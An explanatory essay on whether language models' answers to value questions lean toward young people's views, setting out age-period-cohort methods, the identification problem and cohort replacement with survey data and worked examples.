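# Whose generation do language models speak for? Author age, text date and rater age as sources of value skew

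## Age, period, cohort and the stages of training a language model

A language model is a computer program that learns from a large body of text to predict which words come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and people ask them moral questions as well as practical ones. Young and old people disagree on many moral and political questions, so a model's answers can be closer to one age group's than to another's. Value skew is the gap between a model's answers to value questions and those of a stated population at a stated date. Age-period-cohort analysis, a method demographers use to study how populations change, provides terms for the possible sources of this skew.

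Views on casual sex differ sharply by age. In 2022 the polling firm Ipsos asked UK adults to rate it from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable) for the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of beliefs. King's College London's *A growing liberalisation* (2023) counts answers of 8 to 10 as "justifiable". By that measure, 67% of Gen Z (born from roughly the mid-1990s on) found casual sex justifiable, compared with 55% of Millennials, the generation before them, and 12% of the Pre-War generation, born before 1945.

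Suppose a chatbot gets the same question and picks 8, an answer typical of young Britons and rare among old ones. Young people may have written most of the text the model learned from. Or people of all ages may have written it, but recently. The share of Britons who find casual sex justifiable rose from 10% in 1999 to 27% in 2018 and 42% in 2022, so text newer than the survey would put a model closer to the survey's young respondents even if its writers were a perfect cross-section of the public. Or the people the developer paid to score the model's answers may have been young and given high marks to answers they agreed with. All three explanations could be true at once, and any one of them could produce the 8. *The Generation Gap* (Liu, Maturi and colleagues, 2024) found that the models it tested did lean towards the young.

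### Age, period and cohort effects

An age effect is a difference in answers due to how old a person is, whatever the year. A period effect is a difference due to the calendar year that affects people of all ages. A cohort is a group of people born in the same span of years, and a broad cohort is commonly called a generation. A cohort effect is a lasting difference between people born at different times.

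Bell's *Age Period Cohort models* borrows a conversation about tiredness to illustrate age, period and cohort effects. A man who is always tired blames getting old, which is an age effect. His younger companion suggests stress, because business is down this year, which is a period effect. When the companion admits to being exhausted too, the older man complains that young people these days are quick to whine and that his generation never was, which is a claim about a cohort effect. A single event can have more than one of these effects. In another of Bell's examples, a recession makes everyone poorer while it lasts (period) and leaves the people born during it poorer for the rest of their lives (cohort).

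The distinction matters for a language model because a model stops changing when its training stops. If the gap between young and old is an age effect, a model that answered like a 22-year-old in 2022 will still match the young in 2050, because the 22-year-olds of 2050 will answer much as those of 2022 did. If the gap is a cohort effect, the model will match the 50-year-olds of 2050, who will have kept the answers they gave at 22. A pure period effect would leave no gap between ages in any one year. It would change everyone's answers over time, and the model would no longer match either the old or the young.

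Attitudes to fare dodging contrast with attitudes to casual sex. According to King's College London's *UK now among most socially liberal of countries* (2023), 56% of people aged 18 to 24 thought that avoiding a fare on public transport was definitely or possibly justifiable, against 24% of all adults. Yet the share of Britons who call it outright justifiable was 2% in 1981 and had barely changed by 2022. An age effect, in which people are lax about fares when young and become stricter as they get older, would produce roughly this combination of a large gap between ages and a flat average over forty years. But a cohort effect, in which the leniency is new and confined to people born around 2000, would look much the same so far, because they have not been adults for long enough to shift the average.

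That ambiguity is fundamental, because age equals the calendar year minus the year of birth, so nobody can vary one of the three while holding the other two fixed. In *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, Fosse and Winship (2019) treat age, period and cohort as markers for underlying causes that usually go unmeasured. In their example, the expansion of higher education is probably the critical factor behind cohort differences in vocabulary scores. Similarly, "young author" in training data may stand for youth itself, for a birth year, or for the things that young people write about and the websites where they write.

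### Mannheim and Ryder on generations

The sociologist Karl Mannheim (1928), in *The Problem of Generations*, explored why people's year of birth should have a lasting effect on their values by imagining a society in which one generation lived forever and none followed it. Settled attitudes would probably persist there, and people would have to learn how to forget. In real societies, forgetting happens as people die and others are born. The newcomers make what Mannheim called "fresh contact" with the culture they inherit, and they take from it selectively.

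Mannheim argued that first impressions from early life tend to settle into a natural view of the world, and that later experiences get their meaning from it, whether they confirm or contradict it. Upbringing therefore still shapes the views of someone who spends a lifetime rejecting it. He thought people really begin to question things at about the age of 17.

Mannheim also qualified the idea in ways that matter for calling a model's answers "young". He thought nothing was more false than the assumption that the young are progressive and the old conservative, and he pointed out that old liberals in the Germany of his day were often more progressive than members of the student associations. Which way fresh contact moves people depends on their circumstances. He also thought a shared birth year was not enough to make a generation. Young people in Prussia and in China around 1800 lived through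 different histories, so he did not count them as the same generation. A collection of text from many countries therefore has many sets of young authors. He also thought that when society changes fast, older people become more open to influence from younger ones.

The demographer Norman Ryder shifted the argument from individuals to populations in *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change* (1985, first published in 1965). He used the term "demographic metabolism" for the process by which society persists while its members die and new cohorts enter. Each cohort differs from the last because schooling, peer groups and historical experience have changed in the meantime. Fosse and Winship (2023) explain in *The Anatomy of Cohort Analysis* that Ryder's crucial insight was that a society can change in this way even if no individual in it changes. Like Mannheim, Ryder thought that people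 change most when young and settle after early adulthood.

This process is called cohort replacement. Suppose nobody ever changed their mind about casual sex. If people who answer like the Pre-War generation make up a tenth of all adults, and people who answer like Gen Z replace them, the share of adults who find casual sex justifiable rises by 5.5 percentage points, a tenth of the difference between the Pre-War generation's 12% and Gen Z's 67%. Replacement doesn't explain all of Britain's actual rise. King's College London reports that the share among Baby Boomers, the generation born in the two decades after the war, rose from 8% in 2009 to 30% in 2022, and those are mostly the same people.

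Cohort replacement shifts a country's average view because older people die as younger people enter the population. A growing collection of text also gains new authors, but it keeps the writing of those who have died unless developers remove it. A sermon from 1890, for example, can still be used for training.

### How developers train a language model

Training begins with pretraining. The developer gathers a pretraining corpus, a huge collection of web pages, books, articles, forum posts and computer code. At each point in this text, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A vast number of these adjustments produces a base model.

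A base model continues text and has not been trained to be a helpful assistant. If a user types in the question about casual sex, the model will continue it as documents that begin that way tend to continue. The same question may well get a different continuation at the end of a sermon than at the start of an advice column. Human values enter at this stage through what the authors wrote and through the developer's choices about which sources to include, how heavily to weight them and what to filter out. A filter that removes abuse or pornography will also remove some authors' opinions.

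Fine-tuning comes next and shapes how the model answers. Developers usually start by training the model to imitate example questions and good replies written by people. Developers then pay raters to compare or score answers, usually under written instructions from the developer. A rater might see two replies to the same question and mark the better one. Raters can't read every answer a model might give, so developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a rater would prefer. The reward model scores each answer, and further training pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. Some methods skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly. Developers may also write principles and have a model judge answers against them.

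Values can enter fine-tuning through the people who write the examples, the raters, and the staff who draft the instructions and principles, and those values may reflect both their ages and the year in which they work. If most raters are under 35, their taste in answers could spread through the reward model to every conversation the model has. But strict instructions leave raters less room for their own opinions, so the age of whoever wrote the instructions may then matter more. Fine-tuning may also move a model away from the views of every age group. Liu and colleagues found that a model's answers to some questions were far from every age group's average. They conjectured, but did not test, that training on human preferences produces extreme positions, such as those of "an extreme atheist".

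### The dates of a text and the dates of a test

Recent text is hard to identify because a document can have several dates. The date of writing is the one that bears on values, since it fixes both the period and, together with the author's birth year, the author's age. Publication can follow writing by days or by decades, and a collection date shows only that a copy was still online then. Mannheim, who was born in 1893, wrote his essay in German in 1927 and 1928. An English version came out in 1952, the publisher reissued it in 1972, and a scan is now on a University of California, Santa Barbara website. A program that dates web pages by the day it collects them would assign his views to the twenty-first century. Researchers who know only the publication or collection date can therefore mistake old opinions for recent ones.

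The developer stops collecting a model's training text at one date, researchers question the model at another, and the people it is compared with answered a survey at a third. Liu and colleagues compared a June 2023 version of ChatGPT with human answers from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, for which the American fieldwork took place in 2017, six years earlier. Opinion can change substantially in less time than that. The share of Britons who found casual sex justifiable rose from 27% in 2018 to 42% in 2022. A model that perfectly matched average British opinion on this question in 2022 would look younger than the country if it were compared with the 2018 survey. The difference would come from the date of the survey, not from the age of the people who wrote the model's training text or rated its answers.

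The year on a data point can be later than the year people were interviewed. Our World in Data's *Share of people who think homosexuality is never or rarely justified* (2025) labels each data point with the last year of its survey wave, so figures marked "2022" include interviews from as early as 2017.

### The World Values Survey, and what it means to give it to a model

Much of the human data in this comparison comes from the World Values Survey. Its teams have interviewed representative national samples since 1981, in waves several years apart, using a standardized questionnaire so that answers can be compared across countries and over time. *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's, reports a total of over 450,000 respondents in 120 countries. The questions cover family, religion, trust, politics, migration, science and how justifiable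 things like divorce and bribery are. An eighth wave began in January 2024, and the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey* gives its planned span as 2024 to 2026. Comparing a 2026 model with the seventh wave means comparing it with people who answered between four and nine years earlier.

WVS Indonesia describes the usual method as a face-to-face interview in the respondent's home, with adults aged 18 and over. The British round of 2022, however, mixed face-to-face and online answers, and people may well be franker about casual sex online than with an interviewer in their home. Because of the age limit, the survey has no group of teenagers to compare a model with, though teenagers write a good deal of what is on the internet.

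To give the survey to a model, Liu and colleagues dropped ten questions that only someone with a personal background could answer and kept 249. They wrote each question in eight versions, with small changes to the wording and the order of the parts, and told the model to reply with the number of an option. They then averaged the eight numbers. The averaging was necessary because the model's answers differed between versions on 56.3% of the questions. The differences were mostly small. On 95.5% of the questions, more than half of the replies fell on one option or its immediate neighbours. When the model declined to answer on the ground that an artificial intelligence has no personal views, the researchers coded the reply as missing and left it out of the average. Such refusals are typically a product of fine-tuning, so the method measures skew only on questions that the model still answers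 after fine-tuning.

The comparison used the average human answer for each age group in each country, from 18–24 up to 65 and over. Averages hide differences within a group. For example, a third of Gen Z in Britain did not call casual sex justifiable. The comparison also shows only which group's average a model's answer is near, not how the model came to produce that answer.

One question here is whether a skew comes from the ages of the authors, the years in which they wrote, or the raters and written principles of fine-tuning. The other concerns the alignment target, meaning the values, preferences or principles that developers try to make an AI system follow. The answers are connected because the origin of a skew determines what a developer could do about it. Developers can hire new raters more easily than new authors, and a model that looks young only because it is compared with an old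 survey may need no correction. But knowing the origin would not settle the target. The share of Britons who thought casual sex justifiable rose from 10% in 1999 to 42% in 2022, and somebody still has to decide whether a model should follow either public and whether it should change as public opinion does.

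## Why data alone cannot separate age, period and cohort effects

British attitudes to fare dodging fit either an age effect or a cohort effect, and later surveys will narrow the choice. If the young adults of 2022 are strict about fares by 2042, leniency will look like something people grow out of. If they are still as lenient, a lasting cohort effect could explain it, but so could an age effect that makes people stricter every year, offset by a period effect that makes everybody more lenient at the same pace. No number of surveys can distinguish these two explanations. Nobody can estimate the separate straight-line effects of age, period and cohort from data alone, which is known as the identification problem.

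### The additive model

Most studies start from an additive model, which treats a person's answer as a sum of separate contributions from age, period and cohort. If all three contributions are straight lines, the model is

answer = μ + α × age + π × period + γ × cohort + ε

The slopes α, π and γ are the changes in the answer for each extra year of age, each later survey year and each later birth year. μ is a constant, and ε covers differences among people of the same age in the same survey year. Fosse and Winship write the model more generally, with a separate number for each age group, survey year and cohort, so the effects don't have to follow straight lines.

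Because age = period − cohort, the quantity age − period + cohort is zero for everybody. Multiplying it by any number ν still gives zero, so an analyst can add ν × (age − period + cohort) to the right-hand side of the model without changing the left. Collecting terms gives new slopes:

- age slope: α + ν
- period slope: π − ν
- cohort slope: γ + ν

The prediction for each person stays the same whether ν is 0.1, −50 or any other number. Infinitely many sets of slopes therefore fit a dataset equally well, and no measure of fit can rank them. On a three-dimensional graph with one axis for each slope, these sets form a straight line, which statisticians call the solution line.

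### An invented society

Suppose researchers in an invented country ask adults how far they agree with a moral statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, and get these averages:

| Age | 2000 survey | 2020 survey |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 72 |
| 40 | 52 | 64 |
| 60 | 44 | 56 |

Within one survey, agreement falls by 8 points across 20 years of age, or 0.4 points per year of age. At a fixed age, it rises by 12 points between the surveys, or 0.6 points per calendar year.

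Each comparison mixes two slopes. The 40-year-olds in the 2000 survey are older than the 20-year-olds and were also born earlier, so the fall of 0.4 is the age slope minus the cohort slope. The 20-year-olds of 2020 answered later than the 20-year-olds of 2000 and were also born later, so the rise of 0.6 is the period slope plus the cohort slope. All of the following slopes meet both conditions:

| Account | Age slope | Period slope | Cohort slope |
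|---|---|---|---|
| No age effect | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| No cohort effect | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| No period effect | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |

If there is no age effect, everyone's agreement rises by 0.2 points each calendar year, and each birth cohort agrees 0.4 points more than the one born a year earlier. If there is no cohort effect, ageing lowers agreement by 0.4 points a year, while the period effect raises it by 0.6. If there is no period effect, ageing raises agreement by 0.2 points a year, and each birth cohort agrees 0.6 points more than the previous one. Starting from the slopes with no age effect, ν = −0.4 gives the slopes with no cohort effect, and ν = 0.2 gives the slopes with no period effect.

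The 20-year-olds of 2020, who averaged 72 points, can serve as a check. They answered 20 years later, and were born 20 years later, than the 20-year-olds of 2000, who averaged 60. If there is no age effect, the predicted average for 2020 is 60 + 20 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.4 = 72. The prediction is also 72 if there is no cohort effect or no period effect, since 60 + 20 × 0.6 = 72.

These very different societies would produce different data if the causes of any period effect stopped in 2020. Consider the people who were 20 that year, once they reach 40. With no age effect, they would still be at 72. With no cohort effect, ageing would have lowered them to 64. With no period effect, the stop would change nothing and they would be at 76.

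Even the direction of an effect can be in doubt. The age slope in the invented society could be positive, negative or zero. In a numerical example in *Age-period cohort models* (Fannon and Nielsen, 2018), age, period and cohort slopes of 3, 0 and 1 fit the data as well as slopes of 0, 3 and −2. Later cohorts could therefore score either higher or lower than earlier ones.

### One-off surveys and panels

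Claims about generations usually come from single surveys. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the effects of generation using age-period-cohort analysis* gives the example of a January 2020 survey in which Gen Z and Millennial Americans were more likely than older Americans to want the government to do more to solve problems. A single survey can't show whether the younger groups will still want that at 60, because its younger respondents were also born later.

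Fosse and Winship reject the belief that panel studies, which interview the same people repeatedly, avoid this difficulty. When a panel follows one cohort, age and the calendar year advance together, so the panel measures the age slope plus the period slope. In the invented society, people born in 1980 went from 60 points at age 20 to 64 at age 40, a rise of 0.2 points a year. A researcher with the 2000 survey would report that agreement falls with age and one with the panel would report that it rises, when the true age slope might be zero.

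Combining the designs doesn't help much. A panel of several cohorts, or a long series of surveys, fills in the whole table, but the table contains only two independent pieces of information about the slopes. The rise of 0.6 at a fixed age is the panel's 0.2 minus the single survey's −0.4, so there are only two equations for the three unknown slopes. Rohrer stresses in *Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects* that this holds for any study design and any number of observations. It also holds for texts sorted by the author's age and the date of writing.

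Graphs can hide the problem. Bell (2020), in *Age Period Cohort analysis*, plots one invented dataset twice against age. The lines in the first graph join people surveyed in the same year. Those in the second join people of the same cohort, and they slope the opposite way. Readers are likely to see an age effect in either graph, but that reading assumes there are no cohort effects in the first and no period effects in the second.

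### What the data do settle

The problem affects only linear trends. When a trend changes slope, the timing of the change at different ages shows whether it began in a particular year or with a particular cohort. Suppose that agreement in the invented society had been rising by 0.6 points a year at every age, and that from 2010 it rises by 1.0. The period slope has increased by 0.4, whatever it was before. A change that began with people born in 1990 would instead appear among 20-year-olds in 2010 and would not reach 40-year-olds until 2030.

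Fannon and Nielsen express this with double differences. For age, a double difference is the change in the age effect from 41 to 42 minus the change from 40 to 41. Adding a straight line to the age effects shifts both changes by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. In one example, they compare the change in people's consumption from 2008 to 2009 with the change from 2007 to 2008, as a measure of the financial crisis. Bell describes work on twentieth-century mortality that used this approach to find period effects from the world wars and cohort effects from the 1919 flu pandemic.

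A bend can still mislead because the slope beneath it is unknown. Bell warns that a U-shaped deviation from the age slope might be a true U, with people scoring lowest in midlife, or a slight curve on a steep climb. Bends can also become ambiguous when researchers record age in wider intervals than time, such as ten-year age groups in a yearly survey. *Panel Conditioning in Fixed-Effects Models* (2026) recounts Gascoigne and Smith's (2023) result that, in that case, an analyst can add a repeating pattern to the period effects and subtract it from the cohort effects without changing any prediction. The demographic statistician Holford warned in 2006 that researchers could mistake such a pattern for a real cycle.

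The data also determine some sums of slopes. In the invented society, the age and period slopes add up to 0.2 and the period and cohort slopes add up to 0.6, whichever point on the solution line is true. Studies often report such sums under names like "longitudinal age trend". Bell thinks readers will reasonably take that name to mean an age effect, although the sum includes the period effect.

The sums rule out some combinations of slopes. In the invented society, the age and period slopes add up to 0.2, so they can't both be negative. The period and cohort slopes can't both be negative either. The cohort slope is always 0.4 higher than the age slope, so it can't be negative when the age slope is positive. Four of the eight possible combinations of signs remain. Fosse and Winship argue that researchers have overlooked how much the data narrow the possible slopes, from a three-dimensional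 space to a line.

Straight-line forecasts are also the same in all three accounts. If every trend continues, the 20-year-olds of 2020 will average 76 in 2040. The analyst can make that forecast without knowing why agreement is changing, but it fails if one of the causes stops.

### Choosing one point on the line

To get separate slopes, a researcher has to add an assumption. The most common method by far, according to Fosse and Winship, is to drop one of the three variables, sometimes without mentioning it. A study of the invented society that used only age and cohort would assume there was no period trend and find slopes of 0.2 and 0.6. Dropping period also assumes that period has no bends, which the researcher can test, but no test of the same data can show that the period slope is zero.

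Such an assumption can change a finding. In an earlier study of mental health in Britain, Bell assumed a flat period trend and found that mental health worsened steadily throughout life. Without the assumption, the usual result was a U-shape, with mental health worsening until midlife and then improving. Bell considers the steady decline more plausible but acknowledges that it depends on the assumption.

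An equality constraint assumes that two neighbouring groups have the same effect, for example that being 20 has the same effect as being 21. This is enough to produce an answer, but in the invented society, where every effect is a straight line, it also makes the age slope zero for the whole of life. Treating the years 2000 and 2001 as equal makes the period slope zero, and treating the birth years 1980 and 1981 as equal makes the cohort slope zero. Three assumptions that each seem harmless therefore lead to the three incompatible accounts in the table. Rodgers, in a 1982 critique that Fosse and Winship quote, called such a constraint "exquisitely precise" and warned that small errors in it have very large effects on the estimates.

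When effects are nonlinear, constraining two groups to have equal effects fixes the linear slope at whatever value cancels the difference between their departures from the trend. Smith (2020), in *Age-Period-Cohort Analysis*, shows this for a study of tuberculosis deaths in Massachusetts that he published with William Mason in 1985. Smith and Mason assumed that children under 10 and people aged 10 to 19 had the same age effect, because few in either group died of the pulmonary form of the disease. Without noticing, they had also set mortality to fall by about 1.5% with each year of age. The estimates were sensible. Mortality fell by over 5% with each later birth year and had almost no period trend, which fits the long-standing view that tuberculosis declined from one cohort to the next. Smith admits that the near-zero period trend was happenstance.

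### The intrinsic estimator and multilevel models

Some researchers have looked for a general method that needs no knowledge of the subject. The best known is the intrinsic estimator, which Wenjiang Fu, Yang Yang and Kenneth Land promoted in a series of papers from 2000 on. Of all the solutions that fit the data equally well, it returns the one whose squared estimates have the smallest sum. Applied only to the slopes of the invented society, this rule gives about −0.07 for age, 0.27 for period and 0.33 for cohort.

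We have no reason to expect a society's true slopes to be close to zero in this sense. Closeness also depends on the units. If the researcher measures age in decades but leaves period and cohort in years, the age slope becomes ten times larger as a number, and the rule shrinks it much more strongly. The answer then moves almost exactly to the slopes with no age effect, which are 0, 0.2 and 0.4.

Luo, Hodges, Winship and colleagues (2016), in *The Sensitivity of the Intrinsic Estimator to Coding Schemes*, found the same weakness in published work. A statistical model that uses age groups needs a coding scheme, which sets what each group is compared with. Common choices are the first group, the last group and the overall average. In an ordinary model the choice is only a matter of convenience, because a researcher can convert the results from one scheme into those from another. With the intrinsic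 estimator, the results still disagree after conversion.

Luo and colleagues reanalysed death rates of American women from 1960 to 1999. When effects were coded as differences from the average, as in the original study by Yang, Fu and Land, the period effect on mortality rose through the 1960s and climbed sharply from 1975, but when they were coded as differences from the first group, it fell in the 1960s and was flat after 1975. The estimated mortality of women born in 1870–74 was 2.74 times the average under one coding and 1.65 times under the other. In an appendix, Luo and colleagues proved that for any solution on the line, some coding makes the intrinsic estimator return it.

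Defenders correctly point out that the estimator is unbiased and has the smallest sampling variance of any estimator built on the same coding. But it is unbiased for the point nearest zero, which may be far from the truth. On the Massachusetts tuberculosis deaths, Smith found that it estimated a rise in mortality of almost 6% with every year of age, an idea that the epidemiologist Wade Hampton Frost argued against in 1939.

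Multilevel models contain a different hidden assumption. They typically estimate an ordinary curve for age but treat period and cohort effects as random draws from bell curves centred on zero, which penalises large effects. A long series of surveys covers more cohorts than periods, since even a single survey includes people born decades apart. A given slope therefore produces more total variation when the model assigns it to cohorts. Fosse and Winship think this is why the method usually returns a cohort slope near zero. When they fitted it to American survey data on party identification, trust in others and vocabulary, the cohort effects fluctuated around a flat line each time. In the invented society, the method would probably return slopes close to those with no cohort effect. This default is odd for a method of studying social change, because Ryder and Mannheim expected much of that change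 to come from differences between cohorts.

### Using measured causes

Any two of age, period and cohort determine the third, but the causes behind it, such as a cohort's schooling or a year's unemployment rate, don't follow exactly from the other two variables. If a researcher can measure all the causes behind one of the three, they can estimate the effects of the other two.

Suppose that in the invented society each birth year gets 0.1 more years of schooling than the last, that each year of schooling raises agreement by 3 points, and that cohorts differ in agreement only because of schooling. The cohort slope is then 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, which leaves −0.1 for age and 0.3 for period. These slopes are right only if the last assumption holds. If later cohorts also grew up with less religion, and this added another 0.2 points per birth year, the true slopes would be 0.1 for age, 0.1 for period and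 0.5 for cohort, and the researcher would have the wrong sign for age.

A simple version of the approach replaces one variable with a proxy. In an example from Fosse and Winship, Farkas (1977) used the unemployment rate in place of period to study women's employment. The method fails if the proxy changes in a straight line over time, because it then carries the same information as the calendar. Winship and Harding (2008) studied political alienation in the United States using several causes at once, including education, church attendance, unemployment, the Watergate scandal and whether the president was a Republican. Their model made many more predictions than were needed to produce an answer, so the data could have contradicted it. The model fitted the data well, and period effects dominated.

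Bell thinks the method is limited in practice because it needs good knowledge of the processes that most researchers are trying to discover, and because it is often unclear whether a cause works through periods or cohorts. A medical advance, for example, may help everyone at once, or it may help only those who are children at the time, who then stay healthier for life.

### Bounds

A researcher who cannot defend an exact value for a slope may be able to defend its sign. Suppose there are good reasons to think that ageing does not raise agreement in the invented society, so that the age slope is zero or less. Since the age and period slopes add up to 0.2, the period slope must be at least 0.2. The cohort slope is always 0.4 above the age slope, so it can be at most 0.4.

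Now add the assumption that later cohorts do not agree less than earlier ones, so that the cohort slope is zero or more. The possible ranges are

- age slope: −0.4 to 0
- period slope: 0.2 to 0.6
- cohort slope: 0 to 0.4

Assuming that ageing does not raise agreement, at least a third of the rise at a fixed age comes from period effects, which rules out the solution with no period effect. If ageing does raise agreement, even slightly, the true solution lies outside these bounds.

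Bends can tighten the bounds further. A researcher may believe that an effect never falls from one age group to the next, which is a stronger claim than a positive slope. The data show how far each step departs from the overall trend. If the lowest step is 2 points below the trend, the slope must be at least 2 points per step to keep the effect from falling there. The data can also contradict a set of assumptions. If a theory implied that the invented society had no upward period trend and a cohort slope below 0.5, the observed rise of 0.6 would refute it.

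Fosse and Winship applied bounds to a ten-word vocabulary test taken by 23,824 white American men aged 30 or over. Assuming only that vocabulary does not decline with age overall, they found that the cohort slope had to be at least 0.506 in the units of their model. They then estimated the part of the cohort slope that came from education at 0.888, and treated this as a maximum because later cohorts read less and watched more television. Within those bounds, differences between cohorts were the main source of change. The upper limit depends on a stronger assumption than the lower one, namely that nothing important besides education improved the vocabulary of later cohorts.

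Recent studies make similar assumptions. *Digital exclusion among middle-aged and older adults in China* (2026) assumes the signs of all three slopes: exclusion from digital technology rises with age, falls over time and is lower in later cohorts. *Beyond age and generations* (2025) assumes only the direction in which personality changes with age, and its results suggest that several supposed cohort differences may be period effects that stronger assumptions had hidden.

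### Treating cohort effects as interactions

Luo and Hodges (2019), in *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations*, reject the additive model. They start from Ryder's idea that social change sets cohorts apart when it affects people of different ages differently. A war that changed everyone equally would not set any particular cohort apart. They therefore define a cohort effect as an interaction between age and period, the part of each group's answers that general age and period patterns do not explain. In a table of age by survey date, a cohort's effect is the set of these unexplained parts along the diagonal that its members follow as they get older.

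The model has a unique solution. A researcher first tests whether age and period interact at all, then whether a given cohort's deviations from the age and period effects are larger than chance would produce, and finally whether those deviations average above or below zero and whether they grow or shrink as the cohort ages. The additive model can't show that growth or shrinkage because it gives each cohort one fixed effect for life. Luo and Hodges used over a million survey records to study American women's workforce participation between 1990 and 2017. White women born around 1950 to 1960 worked more than their age and the period would predict, while those born around 1965 to 1980 worked less. Both gaps widened as the women got older.

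The method is good at finding cohorts that stand out from their neighbours, but it can't measure slow, even replacement of one cohort by the next. In the invented society, subtracting 8 points for every 20 years of age and adding 12 for every 20 calendar years reproduces the table exactly, so the model gives a cohort effect of zero, even if the true cohort slope is 0.6. Luo and Hodges answer that readers who complain about missing linear effects are still thinking in terms of the additive model. That is a fair point about definitions, but a society can meet Ryder's requirement that events affect people of different ages differently and still produce a table with no interactions among adults. This would happen if events changed only people under 20, who then kept their views for life, and each year's events pushed a little further in the same direction.

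Fosse (2023), in *Dissecting the Lexis Table*, also turns away from separate effects and summarises the patterns of change in the age-by-period table instead.

### Is any single estimate credible?

Some of this disagreement is about what a separate effect would be. The sociologist Clifford Clogg argued in 1982 that age, period and cohort are "merely indicators of other variables", and that the additive model is an accounting scheme, not a causal one. Fosse and Winship agree, and treat an age, period or cohort effect as shorthand for the total effect of the causes associated with that variable. On that reading, a true cohort slope exists, and a researcher might approximate it by measuring those causes.

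Smith doubts that there are separate period and cohort trends to find. In an example he borrows from the statistician Andrew Gelman, Americans become 1 percentage point more Democratic every year, 1 point more Republican with each year of age, and 1 point more Republican with each later birth year. The three trends cancel exactly, leaving no observable change, so it is hard to say what it would mean for them to exist. Smith finds trends that run in the same direction no easier to tell apart. He generally prefers to assign the whole historical trend to cohorts, set the period slope to zero, and check that the resulting age pattern makes sense.

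That default of assuming no period trend looks risky for moral attitudes. British Baby Boomers became much more accepting of casual sex between 2009 and 2022, and under that assumption the steady part of the shift would have to come from ageing. Smith's own check on the age pattern would probably catch this, since few people think ageing makes anyone more permissive about sex. But the check then relies on an assumption about ageing, which a researcher who uses bounds would have stated at the start.

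Winship is more optimistic. *Age-Period-Cohort Analysis - A Way Forward*, a page on Winship's Harvard website, claims that methods built on explicit and plausible assumptions now give the field a "solid methodological foundation". Bell also thinks assumptions drawn from theory make progress possible, but quotes the sociologist Norval Glenn, who called the search for an assumption-free solution "futile", and the statistician Stephen Fienberg, who called it "unholy". In the newsletter of IMPRS LIFE (2025), a Max Planck research school, Rohrer writes that the problem is as fundamental as it was 150 years ago, though researchers now understand it better.

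Only the defenders of the general-purpose estimators in this dispute believe that the data alone can identify one answer. A single estimate is therefore only as credible as the assumption behind it. Psychologists and historians can debate an assumption such as "ageing does not make people more permissive". They have no basis for debating whether "the true effects are as close to zero as possible under this coding scheme", and a researcher who relies on that assumption cannot find out if it is wrong.

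## How human values change: replacement of generations or change within lives

Researchers need only each respondent's year of birth and the year of the survey to measure how much of a change in public opinion comes from cohort replacement and how much from people changing their minds. They don't have to solve the identification problem, because they can leave open whether aging or changing times led people to change their minds.

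### Splitting a trend

Firebaugh (1992), in *Where does social change come from?*, worked out how to separate the effects of cohort replacement and individual change using repeated surveys that interview different people each time. The data came from the General Social Survey (GSS), which has asked American adults about their attitudes since 1972. Between 1972 and 1988, both effects moved the country substantially away from traditional views of gender roles. Cohort replacement contributed steadily, while the effect of individual change varied erratically from survey to survey.

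Keskintürk (2026), in *Visualizing the Dynamics of Opinion Change*, sets out a version of the calculation that needs only each cohort's average answer and its share of the population. For example, suppose that in the invented society from the discussion of the identification problem, each cohort makes up a third of the adults in a survey, and those born in 1940 have died by 2020.

| Year of birth | 2000 survey | 2020 survey |
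|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 44 | – |
| 1960 | 52 | 56 |
| 1980 | 60 | 64 |
| 2000 | – | 72 |
| All adults | 52 | 64 |

A new third of the population, scoring 72, has replaced an old third that scored 44, which raises the average by 28 ÷ 3, or 9.3 points. The other two thirds have each moved up by 4 points, which adds 2.7. Replacement therefore accounts for 78% of the total rise of 12 points. In real data, cohorts that stay in the population also grow or shrink relative to each other. Keskintürk counts this effect as part of replacement, and adds a usually small third term for cohorts that change in both size and views.

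The 78% replacement share is an accounting result, and the same table also fits an account with no cohort effect. In that account, the period effect produces the whole national rise, but ageing cancels most of the period effect within each cohort, so the calculation still assigns 9.3 points to replacement. A large replacement share means that generations differ for life only if ageing has little effect.

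Estimates for real trends can also depend heavily on the method. American support for laws against interracial marriage fell from 37% in the early 1970s to 16% in the early 1990s. When Keskintürk's figures for those years are added up, replacement accounts for 11.4 points of the fall and change within cohorts for 9.1, so replacement's share is about 56%. Replacement accounted for nearly all of the fall between the late 1970s and the early 1980s, but little more than a third between the late 1980s and the early 1990s. Vaisey (2023), in *Cohorts and Cultural Change*, puts replacement's share of the change on interracial marriage at about 85%. Vaisey's slides describe a multilevel model that compares how much answers vary between cohorts with how much they vary between survey years. This comparison does not measure a share of the trend, which probably explains much of the difference between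 the two estimates.

### Inglehart's thesis

The best-known theory of why cohorts should differ comes from the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who founded the World Values Survey. In *The Silent Revolution* (1977) and later books, he hypothesized that people give priority to whatever is in short supply, and that their basic values mostly reflect the conditions in which they grew up. People who were children during war and depression, whom he called materialists, would therefore keep putting order and economic security first even after they became comfortable. Those who grew up in the prosperity after 1945, whom he called postmaterialists, would take security for granted and care more about free speech and having a say.

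To measure this, interviewers asked people to choose the two most important of four national goals: maintaining order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government decisions and protecting freedom of speech. In western Europe in 1970, materialists far outnumbered postmaterialists among the old, but the two groups were about equal in size among the youngest adults. When Inglehart followed the same cohorts through later surveys, they did not turn materialist as they aged, as they would have if the gap were an effect of age. They moved towards materialism when inflation was high and back when it fell, and the distance between cohorts largely remained.

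Critics have attacked both the measure and the emphasis on youth. Harold Clarke and Nitish Dutt pointed out in 1991 that the list has a goal about prices but none about jobs. When inflation fell and unemployment rose in the early 1980s, people with economic worries had less reason to choose "fighting rising prices", so some of them would have looked more postmaterialist. In *The Rhythm of Modernization* (2021), Raül Tormos stresses how much cohorts change as adults, with attitudes to homosexuality in Sweden as one of his examples.

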